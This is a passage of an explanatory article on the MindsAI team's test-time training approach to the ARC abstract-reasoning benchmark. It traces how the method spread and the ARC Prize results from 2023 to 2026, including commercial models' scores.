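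Training time is a simpler explanation, at least in part, because a large model takes longer over each training step and so completes fewer steps in two hours. Cole and Osman answer that the small model, which trains fastest, also gained less than the base model. That is a fair point, but the small model may have been too weak to benefit. Settling the question would require testing a base model trained on a tenth of the data or a large model with the full training, and they report neither.

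The test also leaves out TTFT without AIRV, so it doesn't show whether TTFT triples the score under any conditions or works especially well with voting, for instance by making the correct answer appear in more of the copies. Some of the 2.6-fold gain from AIRV may come from beam search, because the versions with AIRV also used it, while Cole and Osman describe the model alone as making a direct prediction.

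### Which parts were in the 2023 entry?

The score of 39 comes from a later test than the 2023 entry, which solved 30 tasks with three attempts at each and up to five hours of computing, though on a weaker processor. The later test allowed two attempts per task, which is the ARC Prize rule and suggests a date of 2024 or after. By then the team had also added RE-ARC to its training data. Cole and Osman date that addition to early 2024 and credit it with some of the improvement.

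The 2023 entry very probably used TTFT. That year, Cole and Osman published a post on Lab42's website called *Dataset-Induced Meta-Learning (and other tricks): Improving model efficiency on ARC*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and the title fits the idea of training a model on varied puzzles to prepare it for new ones. In their later paper, Cole and Osman name this post as a basis for two 2024 studies that used TTFT, which would make little sense unless the post covered the technique. ARC Prize's remark that the best system of 2023 used its full five hours also fits a program that trained during the test.

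The date of AIRV is less certain. Lab42's interview with Cole in early 2024 was titled *Test-Time Augmentation to solve ARC*, so the team was solving transformed copies of the tasks by then. It may have done so in the contest a few months earlier, perhaps without the voting procedure it later described. The interview did little to help rivals copy the system. *State of the art*, written by a competitor, summed it up as "Almost no details about the approach."

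The models Cole has released don't settle the question. Cole's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, lists three models and a dataset of 72.3 million rows, all last updated in November 2025. The models are named after CodeT5, a relative of T5 trained on code, rather than LongT5.

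## What happened to MindsAI and its method after 2023?

MindsAI had the highest score in the next ARC contest, but another team won first prize. ARC Prize replaced the ARCathon in 2024 and ran on Kaggle from 11 June to 10 November, with the same 100 hidden tasks. The record at the start was 33%, which *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) credits to MindsAI at the end of the 2023 contest.

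Michael Hodel, the 2022 winner, joined the team for the new contest. Cole and Osman write that Hodel contributed significantly to its success that year, but they don't say what Hodel worked on. The team scored 41% during the summer and 55.5% by the close. It also seems to have changed its language model. Chollet and colleagues say the 2024 entry used a T5 model from the software company Salesforce. This was probably CodeT5, which would match the models on Cole's Hugging Face page.

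ARC Prize paid only teams that published their code, and MindsAI chose not to publish its own. First place went to the ARChitects (Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann), who scored 53.5%. MindsAI scored two tasks higher, a gap far too small to show that it had the better program. Neither team came near the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

Cole and Osman give the team's best score for 2024 as 58%, 2.5 points above the 55.5% the organisers reported. They attribute the higher score to a version with further optimisations and more ARC training. MindsAI most likely ran this version after the contest had closed. The appropriate figure for the contest itself is 55.5%.

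### Ryan Greenblatt's 50%

Days after ARC Prize opened, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported solving about 50% of ARC's public evaluation set with OpenAI's GPT-4o. MindsAI reported 54% on the same set. The record, in the low thirties, was for the hidden tasks, so Greenblatt's score was not directly comparable with it.

Greenblatt's program could not enter the main contest because it needed an internet connection to reach GPT-4o. For each task, GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs. Greenblatt's system ran them on the demonstration pairs and had GPT-4o repair the most promising failures. ARC Prize set up a second leaderboard for entries like this, with scores on the public evaluation set and on 100 unpublished tasks outside the hidden test set. The organisers call those 100 tasks "semi-private" because testing a commercial model on them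 means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. Greenblatt's program scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one.

MindsAI's 54% also needs some caution. According to Chollet and colleagues, the team's 2024 model trained on the public evaluation tasks, so the score means little unless it came from a version that had not yet trained on them. The 41% on the hidden tasks is better evidence. It is close to Greenblatt's 43%, though on different tasks, and MindsAI reached it with far less computing. An entry in the main contest could use the equivalent of about $10 of computing, while the second leaderboard allowed $10,000.

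### How the method spread

Chollet and his fellow organisers write that they first saw test-time training used on ARC in 2023, by Cole and Osman. They say MindsAI inspired many teams to invent their own versions, although it never shared its 2024 code. They also write that all top approaches before 2024 relied on program search, but this overlooks MindsAI, which shared first place in 2023.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the best-known independent tests of test-time training, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). Like MindsAI, they held out demonstration pairs and trained on transformed copies of each task, but they trained a small set of added weights for each task instead of changing the model's own. Test-time training made a model up to six times as accurate. The gains depended most on earlier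 training on similar puzzles, the transformed copies, and separate training for each task.

With this method, a model with eight billion parameters solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks. Akyürek and colleagues then combined this model with one that writes programs. On ARC Prize's second leaderboard, the pair scored 62.8% on the public set but 47.5% on the semi-private one. They published their code, so other researchers could check the method without relying on MindsAI's claims.

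The ARChitects also used an eight-billion-parameter model, Nvidia's NeMo-Minitron-8B, and trained it further at test time. Their main addition was a new way to choose between answers. They checked how probable each candidate grid was in several transformed copies of the task and preferred grids that stayed probable in all of them, whereas MindsAI counted how often its model produced each grid.

Suppose the model gives grid A a probability of 0.4 in each of four copies, and gives grid B 0.9 in two copies and 0.01 in the other two. Grid B has the higher average, 0.455 against 0.4. But multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0256 for A and 0.000081 for B, so A wins. Multiplying suits ARC because a correct answer should remain correct whichever way the grids are turned, while a wrong one may look convincing in only some orientations.

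The table shows why scores from 2024 need their test set beside them.

| Program | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, first report | about 50% | – | – |
| Greenblatt, on ARC Prize's leaderboard | 42% | 43% | – |
| MindsAI, summer 2024 | 54% | – | 41% |
| MindsAI, end of contest | – | – | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | 72.5% (100 tasks) | – | 53.5% |
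| Akyürek and colleagues, combined program | 62.8% | 47.5% | – |

Both test-time training and brute-force program search improved. Agnis Liukis, who competed as "alijs", reached 40% on the hidden tasks with program search, nearly twice the score of Johan Sokrates Wind's program from 2020. Guillermo Barbadillo also scored 40%, using a much smaller language model with test-time training and some program writing.

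### What did the success show about deep learning?

The organisers and MindsAI drew different lessons from these results. Chollet and colleagues concluded that deep learning with frozen weights fails on ARC, and that the key is adapting to the task at test time. They write that no frozen model scores above 11% when it predicts grids directly.

That exact ceiling is doubtful. The organisers' own leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks with plain prompting, and Cole and Osman report that their large model solved 18 hidden tasks with voting but no test-time training. The broader point holds, since both scores are far below the 39 that MindsAI's base model reached with test-time training.

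Cole and Osman accept that frozen models do badly, but they see the results as vindicating deep learning because they count training during the test as part of it.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as deep learning. The more substantial disagreement is about what test-time training does to the model. Cole and Osman think it creates new abstractions, while Chollet and colleagues think it mostly recombines what the model already has. Chollet and colleagues compare it with program search, which builds long sequences from a few general operations. They suggest that test-time training instead makes shallow combinations from the vast number of specialised functions stored in a language model's weights.

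One later system gives Cole and Osman some support. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a tiny network by Liao and Gu with 76,000 parameters. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the original ARC evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on one consumer graphics card. A network with random weights has no learned functions to recombine, so training on a few pairs can sometimes produce a working rule without them. However, Liao and Gu did build some knowledge of symmetry into the network's structure. The pretrained model of Akyürek and colleagues solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks, which suggests that the stronger systems owe much of their success to pretraining.

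### Did heavy training defeat the purpose of ARC?

Chollet meant ARC tasks to be impossible to prepare for, but the leading teams of 2024 prepared on a huge scale. One public collection contains 400,000 artificial ARC-like tasks. Cole and Osman say that substantial training on ARC puzzles is essential for the best results. The obvious objection is that such a program owes its score to practice.

Cole and Osman reply that the practice teaches general habits, or priors, and does not merely give the model solutions to memorise. Their results support them on memorisation, because the fully trained base model solved only five hidden tasks before voting and test-time training. It should have solved many more if its practice puzzles had already covered the hidden rules.

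The practice may still have covered most of the parts of those rules, leaving the model to find the right combination during the test. That would be no worse than Wind writing grid operations by hand in 2020, but it would be a smaller achievement than learning a truly new idea.

The reply is less convincing on efficiency. People can solve ARC tasks without practising on thousands of similar ones. The contest limited the computing a program could use during the test, but not the data or computing used to train it. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so a score of 55.5% after so much practice is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score after very little.

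The organisers later raised a similar worry about commercial models. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning used ARC's usual names for the colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data. They argue that a model can now overfit to a hidden test set without access to it, if the public tasks are similar enough. They could not tell how much this had raised scores, or whether it was deliberate.

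### Programs and direct answers solve different tasks

After MindsAI's first successes, researchers noticed that models predicting grids directly solved rather different tasks than program search did. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues studied this in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), which won ARC Prize's top paper award. They trained two networks with the same architecture on the same artificial problems. One wrote a Python program for each task (induction), and the other wrote the output grid directly (transduction).

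The network that wrote programs did better on precise calculations and on rules that combined several concepts, while the one that made direct predictions did better on fuzzier, more perceptual rules. Both networks had the same architecture and training problems, so the difference most likely came from the kind of answer each had to produce. An ensemble of the two did better than either alone.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that only programs that combine approaches can compete for the top scores, because the best entries using one approach reached about 40%. They count the ARChitects' program, which scored 53.5%, as a combination, but they describe only a language model with test-time training and a way of selecting answers. If that description is complete, the program reached its score by direct prediction alone.

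Later results on harder puzzles also supported combining the two. Case and Danger built a search program without a neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. Combined with the winning neural program of 2025, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The neural program's official score was 24.03%, but on a different set of hidden tasks, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much combining them helped.

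### MindsAI on ARC-AGI-2

By 2025 MindsAI had become the core research team of Tufa Labs, one of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on ARC. ARC Prize 2025 switched to ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks follow the same format but have more complex rules. At least two people without special training had solved each task.

MindsAI finished third, scoring 12.64% on the 120 private tasks, behind NVARC with 24.03% and the ARChitects with 16.53%. MindsAI had scored 15.42% on an earlier ARC Prize leaderboard, but the organisers used separate tasks for the interim and final rankings. This time the team won a prize ($5,000), and its solution is open source. The solution still used test-time training and transformed copies of each task. Its newer techniques included tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the text of a task is split into pieces.

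MindsAI influenced the contest more than its score suggests. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 program, so a descendant of the method Cole and Osman introduced won for the second year running. The low scores show that the method was still far from handling arbitrary new rules. The drop from 55.5% suggests that the priors the earlier models learned from synthetic puzzles were less general than Cole and Osman had hoped, but it doesn't prove that those models had overfitted to the original ARC, since harder tasks lower every program's score.

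### Commercial models overtake the contest

The big AI companies made their gains on ARC mainly by having models write out long reasoning before answering. In December 2024, a month after the first ARC Prize closed, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of the original ARC, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The result fits the organisers' view that adapting at test time is what matters, but because o3's weights stayed fixed while it worked, it also shows that a model can adapt without further training.

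Progress on ARC-AGI-2 took longer. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Poetiq wrote software that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task, according to Chollet and colleagues. The technology news site The Decoder described both older benchmarks as effectively saturated by the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, largely because of such software. IntuitionLabs lists an ARC-AGI-2 score of 97.9% for a system by Confluence Lab in April 2026, but it is unclear which tasks that score covers.

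### Tufa Labs and the results of December 2026

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a program has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize, for entries up to 30 June 2026, with a program called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model's play and that most of the gains came from better base models and letting the model see the board as an image. The description mentions no training during the test, so the win can't be credited to MindsAI's old method.

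The final results came out on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs came second, with a score between 85% and 91.25%, and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Faisal does not name the members of the Tufa Labs team, so it is unclear what part Cole and Osman played.

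Commercial models have improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% using the standard software, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with different software that carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next.
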